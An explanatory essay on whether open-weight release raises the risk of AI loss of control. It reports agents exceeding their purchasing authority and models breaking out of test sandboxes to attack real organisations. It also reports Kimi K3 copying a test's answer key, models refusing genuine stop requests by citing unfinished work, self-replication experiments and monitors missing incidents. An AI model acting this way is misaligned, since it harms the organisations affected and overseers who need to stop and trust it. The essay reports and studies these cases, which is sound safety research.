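Suppose a company sets up an agent to keep its offices stocked. The agent can read the stock records, search suppliers' websites and place orders worth up to $2,000 a month. It must get a person's approval before each order, and it stops when the shelves are full or an employee tells it to.

A company whose AI agent orders from suppliers can require human approval for each purchase in two ways. It can write "ask before you buy" in the agent's instructions, which works only if the model follows them. Or it can build the ordering tool so that no order reaches a supplier until a person clicks to approve it, which works whatever the model does, as long as the agent has no other way to pay.

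| How the company runs the agent | Who can delete the approval rule | Who else might step in |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own agent product, on the developer's servers | The developer, and the company if the product offers that setting | The developer, which can watch the agent and suspend the account |
| The company's scaffold, with a model on the developer's servers | The company | The developer, which receives the requests to the model and can block them |
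| The company's scaffold, with a downloaded model | The company | Nobody with power over the model, though a bank or supplier can refuse an order |

A company that writes its own scaffold can delete a rule requiring a person to approve orders just as easily with a hosted model as with a downloaded one. If the developer hosts the model, it might notice, but it sees only what the scaffold sends to the model and may be unable to tell whether a person approved an order.

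A scaffold can also lose the rule by accident. Long tasks produce more text than a model can take in at once, so many scaffolds replace the older text with a summary. A summary that covers the agent's finished and remaining work may seem complete even if it omits the rule.

In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how agents act when a summary leaves out the operator's limits. In one simulated task, an agent handling a purchase was able to place a binding order but not authorized to. It placed the order in none of 25 runs when the scaffold kept the limits, and in 80% of runs when the summary omitted them. Across ten such tasks, agents exceeded their authority in 62% of runs without the limits and in none with them. The models were the same in both conditions, and the agents could always have finished the task within their authority.

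When researchers deliberately removed the limits, the closed GPT-5.6 Luna overstepped in 62% of runs and the open-weight GLM-5.3-Flash in 42%, so the failure did not depend on open weights. Because the removal was deliberate, these figures don't show how often real scaffolds lose their limits. In another set of six tasks, even agents that still had their instructions overstepped in 9% of the runs where they had the chance.

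Ying and colleagues call any unauthorised effect of this kind "loss of control", even an order for too much paper, which a company can usually cancel. Such an effect is much milder than people being unable to correct or stop an AI system.

### Three routes to losing control

Control in the stronger sense could fail by any of three routes:

- **A deliberate operator** wants an unrestrained agent and deletes the approval and stopping rules on purpose. In April 2023 an anonymous developer set up ChaosGPT, an agent with the stated aims of destroying humanity and achieving immortality. It did no serious damage.
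- **A careless operator** wants to stay in control but forgets a rule, grants too many permissions or leaves open a connection that should be closed.
- **A resistant model** carries on when its operator tells it to stop, or works against attempts to change it.

Loss of control depends most on open weights when someone deliberately runs an agent without restraints. If the agent runs on a downloaded copy of the model, that person may be the only one able to stop it.

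People can run agents carelessly on closed models too, but release lets more people run them with no experienced company watching. A model's resistance to human control comes from how its developer trained it, so it can appear in both open and closed models. Once somebody discovers the fault, the developer can retrain or withdraw a hosted model, but it can't change or recall the copies of an open model that others hold. One advantage of release is that outside researchers can examine the model and might discover the fault sooner.

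The routes can also combine. A model that sometimes ignores a request to stop is a much bigger problem if a careless operator has given it administrator access to a company's network than if it can only draft emails.

### The incidents of 2026

The best-documented recent failures came from expert operators running closed models. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that three Claude models had broken into three real organisations' systems during tests. The company later found a fourth incident. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the hosting site removed it.

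Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, but after a longer investigation it concluded that the models had also dismissed evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no concealment and no attempt to evade oversight. Careless operation therefore explains these incidents better than resistance to control does, although the models' recklessness made the consequences worse.

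A similar but milder incident involved an open-weight model. According to The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026), Frontier Security was testing Kimi K3's defensive skills in an environment whose internet connection had been left open by mistake. The model found the test's answer key online and copied it, but didn't hack anyone. Frontier considers this more worrying than the American cases because those models were unreleased or had their safeguards lowered for testing, whereas anyone can run Kimi K3. Frontier is right that this affects who can misuse the model, but the escape had the same cause as those in the American cases.

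Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, audited 22 incidents from January 2025 to September 2026 and separated the agent's part from that of its surroundings:

chance of overstepping on one attempt = chance that the agent tries × chance that its surroundings allow it

If the purchasing agent tries to skip approval on 2% of its orders, all of those attempts succeed when the ordering tool permits them, and none succeed when the tool blocks them. In 20 of the 22 incidents, the agent's environment allowed the action. An open internet connection contributed to 19 incidents.

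The operator also decides how long an agent keeps trying. Suppose a task is impossible within the rules, and each attempt carries a 1% chance that the agent oversteps and a 9% chance that it gives up. Over 100 attempts, the chance that it oversteps is about 10%, because it will probably give up first. If the scaffold doesn't let it give up, the same model has about a 63% chance of overstepping (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Something like this happened in the fourth Claude incident. Bouke recounts that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but a misconfiguration stopped the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times.

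Kimi K3 is the only open-weight model in Bouke's list of incidents. This is poor evidence that open models are safer. Twelve of the incidents happened in evaluations and only one in ordinary deployment, so the list mostly reflects where companies test agents and report the results. Anthropic found its fourth incident by reviewing its records, and then searched about 481 million transcripts for others. The two affected organisations it had reached by July hadn't noticed the break-ins. Someone running a downloaded model doesn't have to keep records or search them.

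### Whether agents stop when told

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, studied resistance more directly. They inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents working on software tasks, then observed how each of seven models responded. The request had six versions, including a plain instruction to stop and a warning that the budget was nearly exhausted. The scaffold let the model check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its trusted operator. The table shows how often each model failed to comply, over 63,000 tests in all.

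| Model | Weights | Fixing software (SWE-bench) | Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | Real developers' sessions (SWE-chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Open | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | Closed | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |
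| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

On the command-line tasks and the real sessions, every open-weight model failed more often than every closed one. The developers may have trained their models differently, and Qwen 3.8 27B is also much smaller than the leading models. Publishing the weights didn't cause the difference, since it doesn't change them. The result suggests that downloadable models are, for now, somewhat less reliable at stopping.

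The scaffold also made a large difference. In smaller tests without the signature check, Qwen's failure rate on command-line tasks rose from 11.7% to 47.5%, and Claude Fable 5's rose from 0% to 23%, which is worse than Qwen's rate with the check.

Some of these failures were reasonable caution. On the command-line tasks, 39% of the non-compliant answers described the request as suspicious, and an agent that obeys every message telling it to stop is easy to sabotage. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake stop requests in files, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 and Qwen obeyed none. Other failures are harder to excuse. In the real developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the signature check had confirmed that the request was genuine, and many answers gave unfinished work as the reason for not stopping.

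The models in this experiment only had to answer a message, and the operator could have ended the program regardless of their answer. The experiment measured how readily a model stops when asked. An agent that does badly on this measure may still be unable to prevent anyone from switching it off.

### Research that assumes an operator who wants control

Most research on controlling AI is about how an operator can get useful work from a model that might be untrustworthy, for example by monitoring it or restricting its permissions. In early 2025 one critic argued that such research leaves the world with no plan for open models, because it assumes the operator wants to stay in control. But anyone can build an agent on a downloaded model without any of these precautions.

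The critic had asked several leading researchers about this problem in 2024, and they were much less worried about open models than about models inside the laboratories. They usually reasoned that the best closed models would stay ahead, so the leading laboratories would encounter the danger first and warn everyone else, and governments could act before an equally capable open model appeared.

The critic doubted each step of this reply. A laboratory might keep quiet, since even Anthropic's disclosure policy, which the critic thought was probably the strongest, covered only models the company had already deployed. Researchers had not agreed on what would count as a serious warning. Some developers might keep releasing weights anyway, and one capable open model would create most of the risk. Governments had not committed to intervene, and an effective ban would have to cover every major country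 within a year or less.

The events of 2026 support parts of both positions. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported its first three incidents nine days later, which is consistent with the behavior the reply describes. But Moonshot and Z.ai published the weights of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 within the following weeks, and no government stopped them. Perhaps no government should have, because the incidents didn't show that either model was too dangerous to release. But without an agreed standard, it is hard to say what kind of incident would show that.

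A researcher who develops control methods disagreed, arguing that the world is better off if some developers, preferably the most powerful ones, keep their models under control, even if others don't. Controlled models can help defend against uncontrolled ones and compete with them for resources. Control methods don't help if an operator refuses to apply them, but the researcher added that working on them doesn't mean expecting every operator to be careful.

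The distribution of computing power strengthens this reply. A person who downloads a model doesn't get the chips to run thousands of copies, so a company with large data centres could put far more AI to work on defence than a lone operator could on attack. Running more copies helps in a long contest over computer networks, but it helps less when an attack needs little computing and the defence is slow, as may be true of biological weapons.

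The reply also requires the leading models to be under reliable control. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the 2026 incidents. In these tests, its new live monitors reliably caught them, but a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. The methods meant to protect people from others' agents are therefore still unreliable in places, even when a developer tries hard to use them.

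### Abilities that appear after release

The laboratories' head start may be shorter than release dates suggest, because people can get new abilities from old weights. When Meta released the largest Llama 3 model in July 2024, no one had published a cheap way to train a model to reason through a problem at length. By February 2025, researchers had published about 1,000 worked examples that made such training cheap. Anyone with a copy of the model could then apply a method that didn't exist when Meta tested the model.

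Better scaffolds can have a similar effect. An agent that fails a long task because it loses track of its progress may succeed with a better memory. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that small open-weight models in well-designed scaffolds matched leading models on some hacking tasks.

A ban on new open-weight models can come too late to stop a dangerous ability from spreading, because a new training method may also work on weights that are already public. Suppose laboratories discover such an ability in January, and the next open-weight model is due in July. If somebody publishes the training method in March and it works on weights released the year before, the ability spreads four months before the new model is due. The method won't always work on older weights, since a model may lack the knowledge or general skill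 it builds on, but a developer can't easily tell in advance which later methods will work.

One proposal is to limit releases based on how much computing power went into training the model and how accurately it predicts text, rather than on what it can currently do. These measures stay the same when somebody invents a better scaffold. But such a limit would also block many harmless models, and officials would have to set it without knowing which future ability they wanted to prevent.

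### Tests of open models that copy themselves

Some researchers study self-replication because switching off one computer won't stop an agent that has working copies elsewhere. An early paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), found that two models copied themselves in more than half of trials. Its successor, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), reports ten trials per model. The open-weight Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in seven, but the researchers had given it direct access to the machine that would receive the copy.

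In 2026, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade set a harder task, in which the agent had to break into a second machine and install a working copy of a model there. The success rates in the table exclude runs in which the agent refused the task.

| Model | Weights | Runs without a refusal | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 48 of 59 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open | 47 of 124 | 19% |
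| Qwen3.6-35B | Open | 31 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Open | 25 of 26 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 36 of 40 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 36 of 82 | 33% |

The closed models had no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them install a Qwen model instead of copying themselves. To copy itself, a closed model would first have to obtain its weights from its developer's servers, whereas an open model's weights are already public. Removing that step is one of the clearest ways that releasing weights bears on loss of control.

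In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread to three more machines in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single instruction, with each new copy carrying out the next step. This one success shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often it would work.

For a population of agents to grow, each copy must produce more than one further copy on average. A copy would need to attack at least six suitable machines at a success rate of 19% (6 × 0.19 = 1.14), or four at 33%. Success rates would probably be much lower against real targets, because the test machines each had one simple flaw and no defences, and the instructions named the machine to attack. A suitable target also needs powerful graphics processors, which few servers exposed to the internet have. Air and colleagues think finding such servers would probably be the main obstacle.

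However, the researchers didn't fine-tune the models for the task or adapt the scaffolds to them, so a determined operator might do better. Models are also improving quickly. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, compared with 81% for Opus 4.6 nine months later.

The agents attempted all this because the researchers told them to, so the experiment shows what they can do but not whether they would try it unprompted. Air and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute had reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own evaluations. The results are therefore mainly relevant to cases where an operator deliberately instructs an agent to act this way.

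Hacking tests show similar results for open-weight agents acting alone. According to UK AISI / CAISI, Kimi K3 completed a full simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The testers told it to attack and gave it a foothold in the network, which had no active defenders. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) notes that AI systems have already broken into other people's computers and broken out of their test environments, but classes a full escape as still hypothetical.

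### The finding that open release adds no such risk

The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai leaves loss of control out of its list of risks because, Tse and colleagues write, there is "no substantial evidence" that open release makes this risk worse than closed release does. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. Z.ai has an interest in this conclusion because it publishes open-weight models, but the conclusion fairly describes the public record. Closed models account for most of the known incidents, and the strongest closed models score highest on tests of autonomy. In February 2026, before those incidents became public, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current AI systems of any kind posed no immediate risk of loss of control.

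The public record would probably be much the same even if open release increased the risk, because developers can't observe how people use released weights. If an agent on a private computer had behaved as Mythos 5 did, the victims might not have noticed, and no company would have had transcripts to search. Open models have also been too weak so far for the most worrying scenarios, so the lack of serious incidents is weak evidence of what would happen with stronger ones.

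Releasing a model's weights makes it harder to stop an operator who deliberately runs an unrestrained agent, because no other party can switch off the model. This argument that release adds risk does not depend on incident data. The evidence does suggest that such an agent could not yet do much against well-defended systems. That finding depends on how capable open-weight agents are, so Tse and colleagues would have to check it again with each major release.

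## Whether hardware, hosting sites and law restrain those who ignore the rules

A person who ignores a developer's rules still needs a copy of the weights and a computer to run them on, and is still subject to some country's laws. Companies and governments can use each of these to hinder people who would never obey a licence.

### The computer a model needs

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to keep the weights in fast memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them. At 4 bits per weight, which is heavy compression, and with 8 bits to a byte, they take up:

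2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or about 1.4 terabytes

Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill ten of them. Running the model also takes memory for the text it is processing. Providers usually rent these chips in servers of eight, so someone who wanted a private copy would probably use two servers. The table compares Kimi K3 with two small models and GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released in November 2026.

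| Model | Number of weights | Memory at 4 bits each | Hardware that could hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | A laptop with plenty of memory |
| GLM-5.4 | 750 billion | 375 GB | One server with eight H200s |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Two such servers |

Two servers of this kind cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy, but much less to rent. Rental prices vary with the contract and the demand for chips, but at an assumed $3 per chip an hour, 16 chips would cost $48 an hour, or about $1,150 a day. Even at twice that price, a week would cost about $16,000, which a criminal group hoping to extort a large company could easily afford.

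Altering a model can take more hardware than running it. Standard full fine-tuning needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 45 terabytes for Kimi K3, which is the memory of roughly 320 H200s. Other methods need less because they train only a small set of added weights, and abliteration needs no training.

Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open-weight models mainly help well-resourced groups, since serving and fine-tuning them takes a lot of computing power and skill. That is true of private copies, but such a group could also sell others access to a model with its safeguards removed.

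The hardware barrier also falls over time. Gomes cites an estimate that the price of running a model about as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. This is partly because smaller models catch up with larger ones. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. If so, the memory needed for that level of ability has fallen by more than 60%.

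There is hardly any barrier to running small models in breach of the rules. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed models on home computers, where no cloud company can monitor their use. In the summer of 2026, Tech Against Terrorism found versions of an Alibaba model stripped of safeguards online within a day of the model's release. CBS News reports that the group ran one on a laptop and it answered requests about making a toxin and explosives.

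### What a cloud company can detect

Most people who want a model as large as Kimi K3 will run it on a company's computers, which gives that company a chance to notice misuse. Many people already use open-weight models this way. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report that Hall cites.

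How much a cloud company can see depends on what it sells. A company that runs the model and sells its answers can use the same filters and bans as a developer that hosts its own model. A company that rents out bare servers knows who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long. It would have to search the customer's files or memory to learn what the model is doing, and hospitals and banks would not want a provider that did this.

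Patterns of use don't reveal much either, because sixteen busy chips look about the same whether a model is searching for flaws in its owner's software or in someone else's. A cloud company is more likely to learn about misuse from outside, for example when a victim traces an attack to its network. It can then switch off the servers, which nobody could do to a private machine, and give the police the customer's details. But the customer may have used a false identity or an intermediary, and will probably have another copy of the weights. Sending 1.4 terabytes of weights to a new provider takes about three hours at one gigabit per second.

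Gomes proposes building some enforcement into chips, which would produce a signed record of the work they do (attestation) and limit large jobs that lacked one. He acknowledges problems with older chips, with checking records on a large scale and with civil liberties. The proposal would also work better against large training runs than against the removal of safeguards, which can take so little computing that a limit on large jobs would miss it.

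### What American chip rules reach

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. In October 2023, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the restrictions to chips that companies sent to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not say whether renting out time on the chips counted. Chinese companies then rented time on chips abroad that they could not buy. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of advanced American chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

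The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since November 19, is meant to close this gap. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will give more than a set amount of computing power to a company from China or from a list of other countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

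The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which TechCrunch calculated to be about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A company can't avoid the limit by dividing one job among several data centres, because centres that share work count together. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule can apply to previously installed chips if a data centre later starts renting them out in this way.

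Running or altering released weights takes far fewer chips than the limit allows. With 750 H200s, a company could run 46 private copies of Kimi K3, or fully fine-tune one. The rule also depends on where the customer's headquarters or owner is located, so it does not limit how many chips a European gang can rent. Suppliers must find out who a data centre's customers are, but not what those customers ask a model. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that a refusal to identify the customers counts as a warning sign.

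Training a new model takes much more computing power. Moonshot has reportedly had access to about 20,000 Nvidia chips, more than 25 times the limit, through an agreement with Alibaba, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The rule could therefore cause long delays to new Chinese models. People familiar with the two companies told Reuters that GLM-5.5 might slip into 2027, and that Moonshot's interval between major releases could double from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. One of them estimated that Kimi K4 could slip to around the middle of 2027, according to The Business Times' version of the report.

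Part of GLM-5.5's delay came before the rule took effect, and one of these people attributed that part to American companies' improving defences against distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects these defences to slow updates to existing models first, and the chip rule to matter more for the long training runs behind flagship models. His comments appear in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.

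Several things could weaken the rule. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027 to get permission, and the Bureau will decide case by case. Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, although the person who described its operations said that capacity in China could not make up the shortfall. Companies could also use smuggled chips. In July, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips.

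The rule's legal basis is also open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau had earlier advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, and had supported a bill in Congress to extend its authority. The Bureau now maintains that the 2023 rule covered rentals all along.

Even if the rule works perfectly, it won't affect weights that are already public. If Kimi K4 arrives in mid-2027 instead of January, defenders will gain about six months before they face it, but attackers can use Kimi K3 throughout.

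### What hosting sites remove

Chip rules act on developers, whereas a site such as Hugging Face distributes their models to users. It can remove a model, and Yacine Jernite told CBS News that the company regularly acts on models, datasets and apps that break its content policy. But missing safeguards alone evidently don't get a model removed, since tens of thousands of Hugging Face repositories openly advertise that their models lack them.

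Tech Against Terrorism wants public hosting sites to prohibit models that have been stripped of their refusals. Jernite objected that some of the group's recommendations were incompatible with open research and might make the wider ecosystem less safe. A ban would affect defenders who need a model that won't refuse, but a site could instead require people to identify themselves before downloading one.

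Hugging Face had more than two million public models by 2025, so its staff could not test each one by hand. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* mapped how models derive from one another, and a system trained on a few known uncensored models used the map to find the others. A site could use a similar system to choose which models to test. Uploaders might then hide where their models came from, but this would also make the models harder for their intended users to find.

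Moderation can be weak even where a site has more control than it has over downloads. Hugging Face also hosts Spaces, small apps that people can use in a browser. These are much easier to control than a file on somebody's laptop, because the site can switch an app off for everyone at once. In June 2026, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) identified the models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces and tested whether each would undress a person in an AI-generated picture. Seven of the top nine models did so after a single plain request, though the sample is small.

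When a site removes a model, users may upload it elsewhere. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, the image-model site Civitai banned models that imitate real people. By July, users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to the news site 404 Media. People can also share weights directly, without a hosting site. Meta's attempt to remove copies of the first Llama model failed for much the same reason.

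Removing a model from hosting sites probably still stops some people. A teenager who wants to make a fake nude of a classmate might give up if the first few search results don't turn up a copy. Researchers could measure the effect by counting downloads across several sites before and after a removal. If total downloads fell by 80%, the removal would be useful against common abuses, even with thousands of copies still in circulation.

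### Laws for developers

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models must assess and reduce those risks whether or not they publish the weights.

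A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Özcan and colleagues note that the code encourages safeguards before release and clear warnings to later users, because open-weight models are difficult to monitor after release. These duties are easiest to enforce against a company with staff and customers in Europe, such as Mistral. The EU could fine a Chinese developer or restrict its business, but Europeans could still download weights it had published elsewhere.

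In the United States, the federal government relies on cooperation. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, directed officials to design a voluntary testing programme for models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other partners. The order stated that this part did not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

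Officials presented the programme to companies on August 4 but did not publish it. People who attended briefings said it covered only closed models and did not restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Chinese open-weight models are therefore exempt. Including them might have achieved little, because the programme depends on companies that want the US government's goodwill (Axios, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). The exemption could matter more for an American developer of open-weight models.

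The exemption may not last. On August 13, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), citing WIRED, reported that the White House was preparing to include open-weight models in the testing programme once they reached the frontier. But the programme was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so the public couldn't check whether officials had made the change.

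An accord that President Trump and technology executives signed in September is also voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that, under the accord, companies monitor their models during training and use, hire outside auditors and give an independent board committee oversight. A company can monitor a model in use only while it runs the model itself.

Testing also takes money and staff. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

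American officials have considered stronger measures against Chinese models. One would put their developers on the Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access without a licence. Another would let American companies host such models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Both would mainly restrain established companies and would do little to stop a hacker who already has the weights.

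China has the most direct power over the strongest open-weight models, because most of their developers are Chinese. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues found that the rules focused on content control, intellectual property and users' rights rather than testing for dangerous abilities. According to Tse and colleagues, the national standards body TC260 recommends that developers and open-source communities disclose risks and define prohibited uses more clearly.

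A newer Chinese proposal could have a much larger effect. On October 16, 2026, the Ministry of Commerce published a draft that would add 40 technologies, with AI the main target, to its export-control list. It would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies had to start registering such exports immediately, before the draft became law.

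Companies must register when they license a listed technology to someone abroad. An open licence arguably grants such a licence to everyone abroad who downloads the weights, so officials might treat publication as an export. ChinaTalk cautions that it is unclear what counts as exporting a model. If publication counts, the Chinese government could stop a release in advance, which neither the United States nor the EU can do to a company in Beijing. But China has mostly used the list to protect technologies that give it leverage over other countries, so officials might judge a model by its strategic value rather than by how dangerous it is.

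### Laws for people who modify models

Under the AI Act, someone who fine-tunes an existing model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant. In the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the main test of significance is whether the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model.

Removing safeguards takes nowhere near that much. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations in training at six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. Suppose someone fine-tunes away Kimi K3's refusals with one million tokens of examples. Even if every weight takes part in processing every token, the total is:

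6 × 2.8 trillion × 1 million ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁹ operations

For a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, or 200,000 times as much. Abliteration involves no training. Gomes is therefore right to call this a "regulatory blind spot".

A much lower threshold would impose a developer's duties on thousands of people who adapt models for schools, hospitals or languages with few speakers. A better test might be whether a change makes a model refuse far fewer dangerous requests. Regulators would then have to test modified models, exempt security researchers, and find the person responsible, who may have uploaded the model under a pseudonym from another continent.

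Other laws may apply when somebody sells a modified model. Gomes notes that a company that deploys one can be liable under the EU's revised rules on defective products, which gives businesses a reason to check that safeguards have survived fine-tuning. Those rules do little to restrain a person who strips the safeguards from a model and gives it away. The voluntary American programme creates no duties for people who modify models.

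### Laws against harmful use

Fraud, hacking and murder are illegal whichever tool a criminal uses. The executive order of June 2026 directed the US attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on hacking, wire fraud and identity fraud. Prosecutors don't need to show that anyone broke a model's licence, or even that the model was open-weight.

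Laws can also target businesses that make misuse easy. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that turned photographs of women and girls into fake nude images. Ten of the sites later went offline or became inaccessible in California. The EU has banned such "nudification" apps since December 2026, but the ban is too new to have a record.

These businesses are fairly easy to find. They need to advertise, accept payments and keep a web address, all of which depend on companies that a court can order to stop serving them. Someone who runs an image model at home and shows nobody the results leaves no such trail. But if that person posts an image of a classmate, the victim can report it and the police can use it to start an investigation.

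### Why punishment works better against frequent harms

Punishment can prevent harm by deterring people and by stopping those who have already offended. Suppose a fraudster faces a 5% chance of arrest for each crime. After 50 crimes, the chance of at least one arrest is 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), and each arrest prevents later crimes. Investigators also learn from repeated cases, for example by recognising a familiar script or finding that several victims sent money to the same account.

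Someone who releases a pathogen may need to do it only once. If the chance of arrest is again 5%, there are then no repeat offences to raise it to 92%, and an arrest afterwards doesn't undo the pandemic. A court can order a company to refund customers after a fraud, but no individual, and hardly any company, could pay compensation for millions of deaths.

Deterrence also depends on the offender. An extortionist wants to spend the money and so has a reason to fear prison. A person who expects to die in an attack, or who hopes that civilisation will end, has much less reason to fear it. Raising the penalty hardly changes this, since mass murder already carries the heaviest sentences.

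To prevent a single catastrophic attack, the police have to act while it is being prepared. Many countries already let them do so by punishing conspiracy, attempted murder and the possession of certain dangerous materials, but the police still have to notice the plan. The developer of a closed model can report a suspicious conversation, as Anthropic did in some of its biological cases, but no developer can see what someone asks a private copy. In that case, the police would have to rely on other signs, such as a tip from an acquaintance, an unusual purchase of equipment or an order for dangerous DNA.
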